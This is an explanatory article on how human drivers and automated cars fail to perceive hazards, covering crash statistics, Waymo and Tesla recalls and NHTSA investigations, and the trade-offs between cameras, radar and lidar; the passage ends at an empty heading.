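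### How many crashes start with a recognition error

The best American figures come from NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes soon after they happened, examined the vehicles and interviewed the people involved. They then weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes. For each crash they recorded one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. In 94% of crashes, that failure was a driver's:

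| Driver's critical reason | Share of driver failures |
|---|---|
| Recognition error, such as distraction or looking the wrong way | 41% |
| Decision error, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap | 33% |
| Performance error, such as oversteering | 11% |
| Not functioning, mostly falling asleep | 7% |
| Other | 8% |

Recognition errors were therefore the critical reason in about 39% of all the crashes (94% of 41%).

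NHTSA warns against reading a critical reason as the sole cause of a crash. If a driver glanced at a phone on a wet road and hit a car stopped just past a blind bend, investigators would probably record a recognition error, although a drier road, a lower speed or a straighter road could each have prevented the crash. The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that an ambulance crew was sent to, and it ended before most drivers had smartphones.

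In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, estimated that cars that perceived perfectly and never fell asleep, but otherwise drove like people, would avoid only about a third of crashes. Most of the others involved choices such as speeding or wrong guesses about what someone else would do. The institute was testing the common claim that automated cars could prevent 94% of crashes. It used the survey behind that figure but sorted the errors in its own way.

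### Night, fog and small vehicles

About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Joanne Wood and colleagues (2005) had ten younger and ten older people drive around a closed circuit at night and respond when they recognised a pedestrian. Drivers using low beams and facing glare from other headlights recognised 5% of the pedestrians dressed in black. They recognised every pedestrian when there was no glare and the pedestrians wore reflective strips on their joints, which made the walking pattern visible.

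Drivers also misjudge speed in fog. In 1998 Robert Snowden and colleagues reported that people in a simulator drove faster as fog thickened, apparently because a faint scene seems to move more slowly. But real fog hides distant things more than near ones, and when Paolo Pretto and colleagues reproduced this in a simulator in 2012, people overestimated their speed and slowed down. Fog is still dangerous because drivers may not slow down enough to stop within the distance they can see.

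Small vehicles cause another error. People tend to judge that an approaching motorcycle will arrive later than a car at the same distance and speed. Part of the reason is how its image grows. A vehicle of width W at distance d covers an angle of about W/d, so if the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of

W × v / d².

People start to notice this growth at about 0.003 radians per second. For a driver travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), the image of a stationary car 1.8 metres wide reaches that rate at 129 metres, and the image of a stationary motorcycle 0.8 metres wide reaches it at 86 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 97 metres to stop. A driver relying only on the growth of the image would therefore notice the car with 32 metres to spare but the motorcycle 11 metres too late. Brake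 lights, hazard lights and queues ahead usually give an earlier warning.

A camera can do better on this cue. The 32-pixel-per-degree camera described earlier would show the stationary car growing by one pixel in half a second from 214 metres away. If a car with such a camera hits a stopped vehicle in clear daylight, low resolution is unlikely to be the cause.

### Response times

Perception-response time depends mostly on how much the driver expects the hazard. The human figures below come from Marc Green's review of the research (2000) and an experiment by Paul Olson and Michael Sivak (1986), in which drivers came over a hill and found an obstacle in their lane. Michail Makridis and colleagues measured the response times of adaptive cruise control in 2019.

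| Situation | Response time | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, expected signal | 0.7 to 0.75 s | 19 to 21 m |
| Driver, brake lights ahead | 1.25 s | 35 m |
| Driver, complete surprise | 1.5 s | 42 m |
| Driver, slowest 5% facing the obstacle over the hill | 1.6 s or more | 44 m or more |
| Allowance in American road design | 2.5 s | 69 m |
| Adaptive cruise control, car ahead slows | 0.8 to 1.2 s | 22 to 33 m |

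Newer systems calculate much faster. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from 2025, produces a plan in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers less than 3 metres. That figure excludes the several frames the software may need to confirm that an object is real and the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a car can detect someone early and respond late. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, roughly 100 metres away, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but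 Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

Much of a machine's advantage comes from never looking away. In 2022, Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, placing it in the car that had to react to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, while a model of an unimpaired human driver who always watches the danger avoided 62.5%. Both figures come from Waymo, but the small gap between them suggests that attention matters more than faster reflexes.

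### Where the machines went wrong

A car can fail to detect something, misread what it has detected, or read it correctly and choose badly. The table sorts the main failures in recent official records:

| Failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Cars with comma.ai devices hit stopped vehicles | Not known |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | Detected the bus, misjudged the situation and drove on |
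| Waymo cars passed school buses after the repair | Not known |
| Waymo cars passed ramp closure signs | Did not recognise the signs |
| Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Misread the closure, chose badly or both |
| Waymo cars entered flooded lanes | Detected the water but only slowed down |
| Waymo cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Not known |
| Teslas braked for no reason | Not known |

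Flooded lanes are the simplest example of an automated car making a bad choice. A Waymo car on a faster road might detect water it could not drive through and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The table leaves out small objects. NHTSA (2026) sorted 127 frontal crashes in which automated driving was on and no other driver was involved. In 102 of them, the car hit something in a broad group that includes stationary objects, debris, chains, cables, speed bumps and automatic gate arms. Pedestrians and animals accounted for 19 crashes and parked vehicles for six. A car may fail to detect a thin object such as a chain or gate arm, or its software may detect the object and treat it as harmless, and these counts do not distinguish between the two.

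### Stopped vehicles

Comma.ai sells devices that owners fit to their own cars. The devices run OpenPilot, the public driver-assistance software from the road-patch experiments. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 30,000 of them after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured 11 others. NHTSA's early view is that OpenPilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles. That wording leaves open whether the software missed the vehicles or detected them and failed to respond.

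In one of the fatal crashes, apparently in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two back-seat passengers. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, another developer's modified version of OpenPilot, so comma.ai's own software might have behaved differently.

Comma.ai warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control, and that OpenPilot limits how hard it brakes. That limit could cause a crash even when the software detects the vehicle. If the limit were 3.5 metres per second squared, a common ceiling for adaptive cruise control, the car would need 110 metres to brake to a stop from 100 km/h. With a one-second response time, the software would have to start responding 138 metres away, while a person braking hard could wait until 97 metres away.

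Larger carmakers have had the same trouble. The NTSB investigated two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords with automated steering and speed control hit stationary vehicles on interstate highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that ended in 2024, NHTSA found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.

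A person was supposed to be watching the road in all these cars. *Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research linking more automation with less attention to the road ahead. Driver assistance can therefore turn its own errors into crashes, because the driver who should notice the stopped police car is more likely to be looking elsewhere.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo car that approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

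The car had detected the bus, since it stopped for it and steered around it. Waymo explained the behaviour that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path, even though the law requires cars to stay stopped to protect the children.

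Waymo installed a repair in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. NHTSA's investigators also wrote to Waymo about a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin, and asked whether the company had stopped driving there while children travelled to and from school.

The repair does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA reopened the question because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The cause of the later incidents is unknown and may be unrelated to the courtesy rule.

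Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. In 2024 an association of state school transport officials asked bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day, and estimated more than 40 million in a school year. Those were lapses or choices by individual drivers, whereas Waymo's error came from one software release and affected the whole fleet within weeks.

Some Teslas have also stopped at red lights and then driven on while the light was still red. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 58 incidents in which Teslas using *Full Self-Driving* ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The incidents involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some owners complained that the car's screen had shown the wrong signal colour, which would mean the car misread the light. The cars that stopped and then drove on may have either misread the light or made a bad choice.

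### Closed lanes, police officers and emergency scenes

Roadworks and emergencies replace the usual road rules with temporary ones, which drivers work out from cones, signs, flares and gestures. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned motorway roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

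By the end of June every driverless Waymo car had new software that recognised roadworks better, gave them more weight and slowed the car when roadworks seemed likely. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help, neither of which depends on what the car sees.

Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents with closed lanes, none involving a collision or injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It is still working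 on a permanent repair.

Waymo's other recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the fault with new software. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the problem as difficulty with junctions under manual control. The public accounts do not establish whether the cars missed the officer's signal, mistook "wait" for "go", or gave more weight to a green light overhead.

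In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, urged developers to stop driverless cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department's warning that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". Emergency vehicles are relatively easy to detect because they are large, brightly coloured and covered in flashing lights. It is harder for a car to work out that a hose across the road means the road is closed, or that an officer is waving at it and not at the car behind.

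### Braking for nothing

False alarms can make a car undriveable, so its software has to weigh them against collisions. If the software gives an obstacle a probability p of being real, braking is worthwhile when

p × (cost of hitting it) > (1 − p) × (cost of braking needlessly).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the estimated probability of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. For objects at that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 stops would be needless. Lowering the threshold causes more phantom braking, and raising it causes more collisions with stopped vehicles. Reducing both requires better perception, which moves the estimated probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

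In 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had updated its software early in 2022. 钛媒体's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) gives 300 reports when the case opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed. The slowing did not move the cars out of their lanes or bring following vehicles close enough to cause a crash. Reports fell sharply, though this may be partly because owners grew used to the problem. Neither article explains what the software had mistaken for a hazard.

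TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two fatal crashes in October 2025, in Arizona and Florida, in which a Tesla stopped on a busy road and another vehicle hit it. Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports suggesting that driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. This does not establish that the software stopped the cars, because the drivers could have done so.

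First accounts of such crashes can be wrong. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

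NHTSA is separately investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility, such as glare, fog and dust, where the cameras themselves may have captured too little detail.

### What a driver infers

A driver who sees a ball roll out from between two parked cars slows down in case a child follows, but an automated car could correctly label the ball as a small, soft object and continue without slowing.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much seeing a ball raises the chance that a child is about to run out. Suppose a child is about to run out from behind 1 in 100,000 parked cars, a ball comes out first in a tenth of those cases, and a ball rolls out with no child behind it at 1 in a million parked cars. Among 100 million parked cars, 1,000 have a child about to run out, 100 of them after a ball, and another 100 have a ball but no child. Seeing a ball therefore raises the chance of a child from 1 in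 100,000 to 1 in 2. A network can learn this connection from driving recordings only if they contain enough balls, and enough children or braking drivers after them.

People are not always good at this kind of inference either. Anuj Pradhan and colleagues (2005) tracked drivers' eyes in a simulator as they passed places that could hide a hazard, such as a lorry parked just before a pedestrian crossing. Newly licensed teenagers looked at the right spot about a third of the time, and drivers over 60 about two-thirds.

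In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA recorded that the crash happened within two blocks of a primary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind one of those vehicles and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

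Waymo's comparison assumes that both drivers were going 17 mph when the child appeared, although there were already reasons to slow down. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. A car that began braking at the same spot from 10 mph would have stopped in 1.4 metres, without touching the child. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the surroundings. Many human drivers would also have been going 17 mph or more, so if the car failed, it failed to match a careful driver.

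### Models that use language or video prediction

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about things like children, balls and schools, so developers now use them to supply knowledge that driving recordings lack. Before it plans a path, Alpamayo-R1 writes out a short chain of cause and effect, for example that a pedestrian is near the kerb, so the car should slow. Nvidia reported that the model planned up to 12% better in difficult cases than a similar model that only outputs paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation.

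Xiang and colleagues used a language model's reasoning to alert the driver instead. Their software found and tracked pedestrians in dashcam video, estimated their distance and whether they were on the pavement or the road, and turned the results into text. GPT-3.5, a very old OpenAI model by now, then picked out the people who might step into the road. A display on the windscreen marked them with yellow corners, which shrank to a small triangle once an eye tracker registered that the driver had looked. In a study with 41 drivers, the display improved their recognition of roadside risks. The system's weak point was detection, because the software found only 57.5% of the pedestrians in a test set and the language model could not reason about the others. The researchers attribute many of the misses to distant pedestrians, who matter less.

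Better reasoning about scenes has not yet made automated cars reliable in unusual situations. Waymo's driving software included a vision-language model by 2025, but its cars were still entering closed lanes in November 2026. The school bus failure also came from a wrong inference about what the bus needed.

Other developers train world models, which are networks that learn how a scene is likely to change, often by generating the next frames of video. A car can use one to predict the results of braking and of driving on, then compare them. Developers also use world models to simulate rare events for training. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one that generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have hardly ever encountered.

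A generated scene is useful only if the people in it behave as real people would. Rahmani and colleagues name two unsolved problems. Small errors can build up as the model predicts further ahead, and the model has to predict correctly what would happen if the car acted differently than it did in the recording. For example, a recording of a driver who slowed for a ball does not show whether a child would have run out in front of a car that kept going.

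## Are cameras enough without radar or lidar?

Cameras can probably gather enough information for a car to drive as well as people do in clear weather. They do worst in low sun, fog and dust, where people also see badly. American investigators are examining nine crashes in which Tesla's camera-only software kept driving in such conditions and warned the driver late or not at all. Radar keeps working in all three conditions, while lidar works in glare but loses much of its range in thick fog.

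### The argument from human eyes

Tesla began dropping radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that cameras had become so good that radar only made the signal noisier. Musk added, "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets." At its strongest, the argument for cameras alone has four premises:

- People drive with their eyes, so light carries enough information for driving.
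- Engineers design roads for eyes, with painted lines, coloured lights and written signs.
- Sensors that disagree force the software to choose between them, and it may choose wrongly.
- Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car, so a carmaker can collect recordings from millions of drivers.

If all four hold, developers should put their effort into the neural network behind the cameras, which they need in any case.

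People drive mainly by sight, and even people with one eye or no hearing can drive safely. This shows that a good enough brain can drive using vision, but not that today's neural networks are good enough. People who argue from this that cameras are enough are also treating human performance as the goal. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and a company that wants to do better may want its cars to have senses that people lack, much as airline pilots use instruments to land in fog.

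The premise about roads shows that a car needs cameras. Radar and lidar cannot tell a red light from a green one. In Schoettle's 2017 comparison, both were poor at tracking lanes, and radar was also poor at distinguishing types of objects. But a car that needs cameras may still benefit from other sensors.

### What radar measures

A car's radar sends out radio waves, usually at about 77 gigahertz, and times the echo. The distance is

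d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. An echo from a car 100 metres away takes 667 nanoseconds. Movement also shifts the echo's frequency by

Δf = 2 × v × f / c,

where v is the closing speed and f the radar's frequency. If the gap closes at 20 metres per second, the shift is about 10,300 hertz, which a radar can measure within a few hundredths of a second. A camera has to infer the same speed from how the other car's image grows, and at 100 metres that takes about half a second of frames.

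Ordinary car radar measures direction poorly. The width of its beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, the beam is 2.2 degrees wide, or 3.9 metres across at a distance of 100 metres. That is wider than a lane, so the radar can't distinguish a car stopped in the lane from one stopped on the shoulder.

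Bridges, signs and parked cars approach at the car's own speed, just as a stopped car in the lane does. To avoid braking for every bridge, older cruise control systems ignore most radar echoes from stationary objects. Radar therefore does not guarantee that a car will avoid stopped vehicles. The Fords in the two 2024 crashes that the NTSB investigated had both radar and cameras. Newer "imaging" radars combine many small antennas to narrow the beam to about one degree.

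Fog droplets and dust grains are far smaller than radar's wavelength, so the waves pass them almost unchanged. Even in heavy rain, an echo from 100 metres away keeps more than half its strength.

### What lidar measures

Lidar uses the same timing formula with pulses of laser light, and aims them much more finely. If neighbouring beams are a tenth of a degree apart, about five rows of them hit a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 200 metres. Each beam that hits measures the distance to within a few centimetres, whereas the pair of cameras described earlier would be off by about 18 metres at that range.

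Lidar can also measure an object without identifying it. A network that wasn't trained on examples of sofas on motorways may fail to label one, but the lidar still detects something solid and a metre high in the lane.

Lidar provides its own light, so it works in the dark, and a filter keeps out most sunlight. Fog is a bigger problem. Suppose people can see for a distance V before a dark object fades to 5% of its contrast. Fog then reduces contrast at distance d by a factor of about e^(−3d/V). A camera loses contrast over one trip through the fog, but a laser pulse has to travel out and back:

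| Distance, in fog with 100 m visibility | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar pulse left after the return trip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The droplets also send back false echoes of their own. Very sensitive detectors can make up for some of the loss, but in thick fog lidar may be no better than a camera. The three sensors have quite different weaknesses:

| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
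|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Picture washes out | No effect | Slightly shorter range |
| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lamps | No effect | No effect |
| Thick fog or dust | Loses contrast with distance | Almost no effect | Weak and false echoes |
| Stopped car far ahead | Visible if the network recognises it | Hard to place in a lane | Measures its shape and distance |
| Signs and signals | Can read them | Cannot read them | Cannot read them |

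### Do extra sensors confuse a car?

In theory, another measurement should never hurt. If a camera estimates a distance x₁ with a typical error σ₁, and radar estimates x₂ with a typical error σ₂, the best combined estimate is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If the camera measures a car's distance as 100 metres, give or take 10, and the radar measures it as 92 metres, give or take 1, the combined estimate is 92.1 metres, because the radar is more accurate and gets a hundred times the weight.

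The formula fails when the two sensors measure different objects. If the radar's echo came from a sign gantry 60 metres away, the software would put the car at 60.4 metres and brake hard unnecessarily. Musk's complaint about noise is therefore plausible for the coarse radar that Tesla used in 2021.

Musk seems to have objected to that radar in particular. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. In a private message, Musk reportedly conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said no good enough radar existed. Such radars are now widely available.

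Removing radar also didn't stop Teslas from braking for no reason. The Washington Post counted 107 complaints to NHTSA in the three months before February 2022, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. The increase suggests that cameras alone could cause false alarms too, though some of it may have come from publicity or other software changes. Reports had fallen sharply by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2026, which suggests that Tesla could reduce false alarms without radar.

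Many developers now let a neural network learn how to combine the sensors instead of applying a fixed formula. With enough examples, it can learn that a strong radar echo below a bridge usually isn't an obstacle when the camera shows a clear road. It can also learn to give the radar more weight than the camera in fog, if its training recordings include enough fog.

### Cheap cameras and large fleets

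Tesla once wrote that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. At that rate, the fleet covers Waymo's total of 271 million driverless miles in about 32 hours. Tesla's cars can therefore record rare events that a small fleet might not encounter for years.

Most of those miles are routine, and Tesla collects only selected clips. A network also learns little from recordings about what the cameras failed to capture. If glare hides a stopped lorry, the recording shows only glare, and labelling the lorry requires another source of data, which a few test cars with lidar can provide. Luminar, a lidar maker, said Tesla was its largest customer in the first quarter of 2024.

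The argument that lidar is too expensive has weakened since Tesla first made it. An early roof-mounted lidar with 64 lasers cost about $75,000, while the Chinese maker Hesai announced in late 2024 that its next model would sell for under $200. Carmakers still have to pay to install it, clean it and process its data, but they no longer have to limit lidar to small fleets.

### The investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

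NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving* on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust among the causes of the poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

On 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more incidents. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes an engineering analysis as the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

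The investigation concerns degradation detection, software that detects when a car's sensors are impaired and warns the driver. Tesla added this software when it began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each the driving software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

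Radar is best at detecting vehicles ahead, especially moving ones. Pedestrians return a much weaker echo. Radar might therefore have helped more in the crashes with vehicles than in the fatal pedestrian crash, though NHTSA has not tested whether it would have helped in either case.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day it began work on an update to better detect when the cameras' view is degraded. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. The effect might have been only an earlier warning, which the driver could still have missed. NHTSA doubts that even the updated software warns drivers properly, and in March it did not know when Tesla had released the update or to which cars.

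Nine crashes among millions of cars is a small number, but it is probably too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) also lists no owner complaints behind the engineering analysis. People crash in glare and fog too, but a fair comparison with them would need the number of miles driven in poor visibility. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a page of safety statistics, that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather or lighting.

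### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" that Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and asked for every email, test record and report connected with it.

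The document does not appear to be public, so its title is weak evidence of what Tesla knew. It might describe a single crash that radar would have prevented, or a proposal that other engineers rejected. The agency also asked how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how many seconds pass between the loss of visibility and the warning. Those answers may matter more, because they would show how well the system works in poor visibility.

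NHTSA also asked about the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, when it also removed the chime. A driver looking at the road or at a phone can easily miss a silent yellow message. The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each matched what the system could do.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for the question about how Tesla had reduced needless braking in poor visibility. By early December, there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or the case being closed. Electrek reports that engineering analyses usually finish within 18 months, which would mean this one finishes by September 2027.

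### Failing to see and failing to notice

A car with poor perception can still be safe if its software detects the problem in time to slow down, warn the driver or stop. The danger is that the problem goes undetected and the car keeps driving normally. Suppose a perception system gives the planning software a list of nearby vehicles. If sun glare hides the only vehicle nearby, a stopped lorry, the list is empty, just as it would be on an empty road, so the planning software can't distinguish the two cases.

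To distinguish an empty road from a blinded camera, software has to check the image as well as its list of detected objects. It can look for patches where every pixel is at maximum brightness, or for a general loss of contrast. It can also check whether lane lines have vanished or a tracked car has disappeared without leaving the road. If a map shows a sign that should be visible but the camera doesn't detect it, the camera may be blinded.

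Radar offers a simpler check. If it detects something moving 80 metres ahead and the camera shows nothing there, one of them is wrong, and the car has a reason to slow down before it knows which. Such disagreement can be useful even when the camera is by far the better sensor, although advocates of using cameras alone treat it as a nuisance.

Any such check also raises false alarms. Suppose a car's cameras are dangerously blind for 1 minute in 10,000. If the check catches 90% of those minutes and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of the others, about 100 of every 101 alerts will be false. Drivers would soon ignore a loud red warning that was usually false. Tesla may have softened its alert for this reason, though it has not publicly explained the change.

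The warning also has to come early. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated driving and found an average response time of 2.7 seconds. At 70 mph a car travels about 85 metres in that time and needs another 70 metres to stop under hard braking. To avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, the driver needs the alert about five seconds before the car would reach it.

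### How people drive in the same glare and fog

People usually know when the sun is in their eyes, and they squint, lower the visor or slow down, but they still crash more in bright sunshine. Donald Redelmeier and Sheharyar Raza (2017) studied 6,962 patients hospitalised in Toronto after life-threatening crashes, and compared the weather at the time of each crash with the weather at the same hour one week earlier and one week later. The risk of such a crash was 16% higher in bright sunshine. Redelmeier and Raza suspected that strong light makes people misjudge distance and speed, so glare may explain only part of the increase.

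Drivers slow down in fog, but not enough. On an Idaho motorway, Liang, Kyte and colleagues (1998) found that fog slowed drivers by an average of only 8 km/h. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, slowing from 110 to 102 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 112 metres to 100. A driver who can see only 60 metres ahead would have to slow to 73 km/h to stop within that distance.

Herschel Leibowitz and Alfred Owens proposed in 1977 that poor light at night impairs drivers' ability to recognise objects much more than their ability to steer. Drivers can still keep to their lane easily, so they feel in control and don't realise how little else they can see. NHTSA describes a similar fault in Tesla's software, which continued to steer after it had lost track of the vehicle ahead.

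Neither the Tesla's driving system nor its human driver, who was also responsible for watching the road, prevented the fatal crash. According to Bloomberg's 2025 account, the victim had left her car on an Arizona motorway to help direct traffic around an earlier collision, and a low sun was in approaching drivers' eyes.

A machine could do better than people here without seeing any farther, by braking sooner. If a car can detect obstacles 60 metres away and starts braking within half a second, it can safely travel at 92 km/h, compared with 73 km/h for a person who sees the same distance. But it needs degradation detection to recognise that its range has shrunk to 60 metres, and it must then keep to 92 km/h or less.

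### Can photon counting remove glare?

Tesla said in April 2025 that it eliminates the degradation caused by glare by giving its network the image sensor's raw light measurements, a method it calls "direct photon counting". Musk, quoted by Teslarati, blames the usual image processing for washing out pictures taken towards the sun.

Raw photon counts can preserve detail that an ordinary picture loses. Suppose a dark car sends 1,000 photons to each pixel, the road beside it sends 1,200, and sunlight scattered by the windscreen adds 20,000 to both. An ordinary picture might spread 256 brightness levels over a range from 0 to 40,000 photons, or about 157 photons per level, so the car and the road would differ by barely one level. The raw counts of 21,000 and 21,200 still differ by 200. Random error in a single pixel is about 145 photons, but averaging over 25 pixels cuts it to 29, so the car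 stands out.

If the pixel could hold only 20,000 photons, it would fill up on both the car and the road. The two readings would then be identical, and no software could separate them. A shorter exposure avoids this but collects less light from the car. Photon counting can therefore greatly reduce glare, but not eliminate it.

Raw sensor counts also help in fog. When visibility is 100 metres, a network that could detect a 1% contrast would find a dark car from about 150 metres away. But detecting such a faint contrast would require averaging over many pixels, and a distant car covers few.

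At least some of Tesla's software was also using photon counts before the crashes, including the fatal one in November 2023. *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points*, by the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, dates the first public use to January 2022, when it reportedly improved the share of stationary objects found by 3.9%. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla owners test FSD Beta 10.69.25 during the cold Christmas holidays* describes photon counting in a later version that Tesla meant to handle rain and snow better. The version Tesla announced in 2025 may do more, and NHTSA has asked for test results and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

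Later updates deal with visibility in smaller ways. Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, mentions a new alert for film on the inside of the windscreen, which scatters sunlight across the camera's picture. The alert detects a form of degradation that the owner can fix. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6*, owners can now also view the cameras' pictures on the screen even when the car is not in Park. A driver could use them to check for glare or film, but would have to look away from the road.

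Tesla began releasing version 15 of *Full Self-Driving* to customers on 21 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports that Tesla has replaced the part that interprets camera images with one trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla claims that a person must step in to prevent something serious 25 times less often than before, but it has not published the earlier rate.

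Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 also chooses more suitable speeds in bad weather. That could improve safety in fog more than sharper detection would. Neither Nedelea nor Faisal mentions a change to the glare warnings. The new driving features need Tesla's newer HW4 computer, so owners of older cars in the investigation will not get them for now.

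### Tests of cars with different sensors

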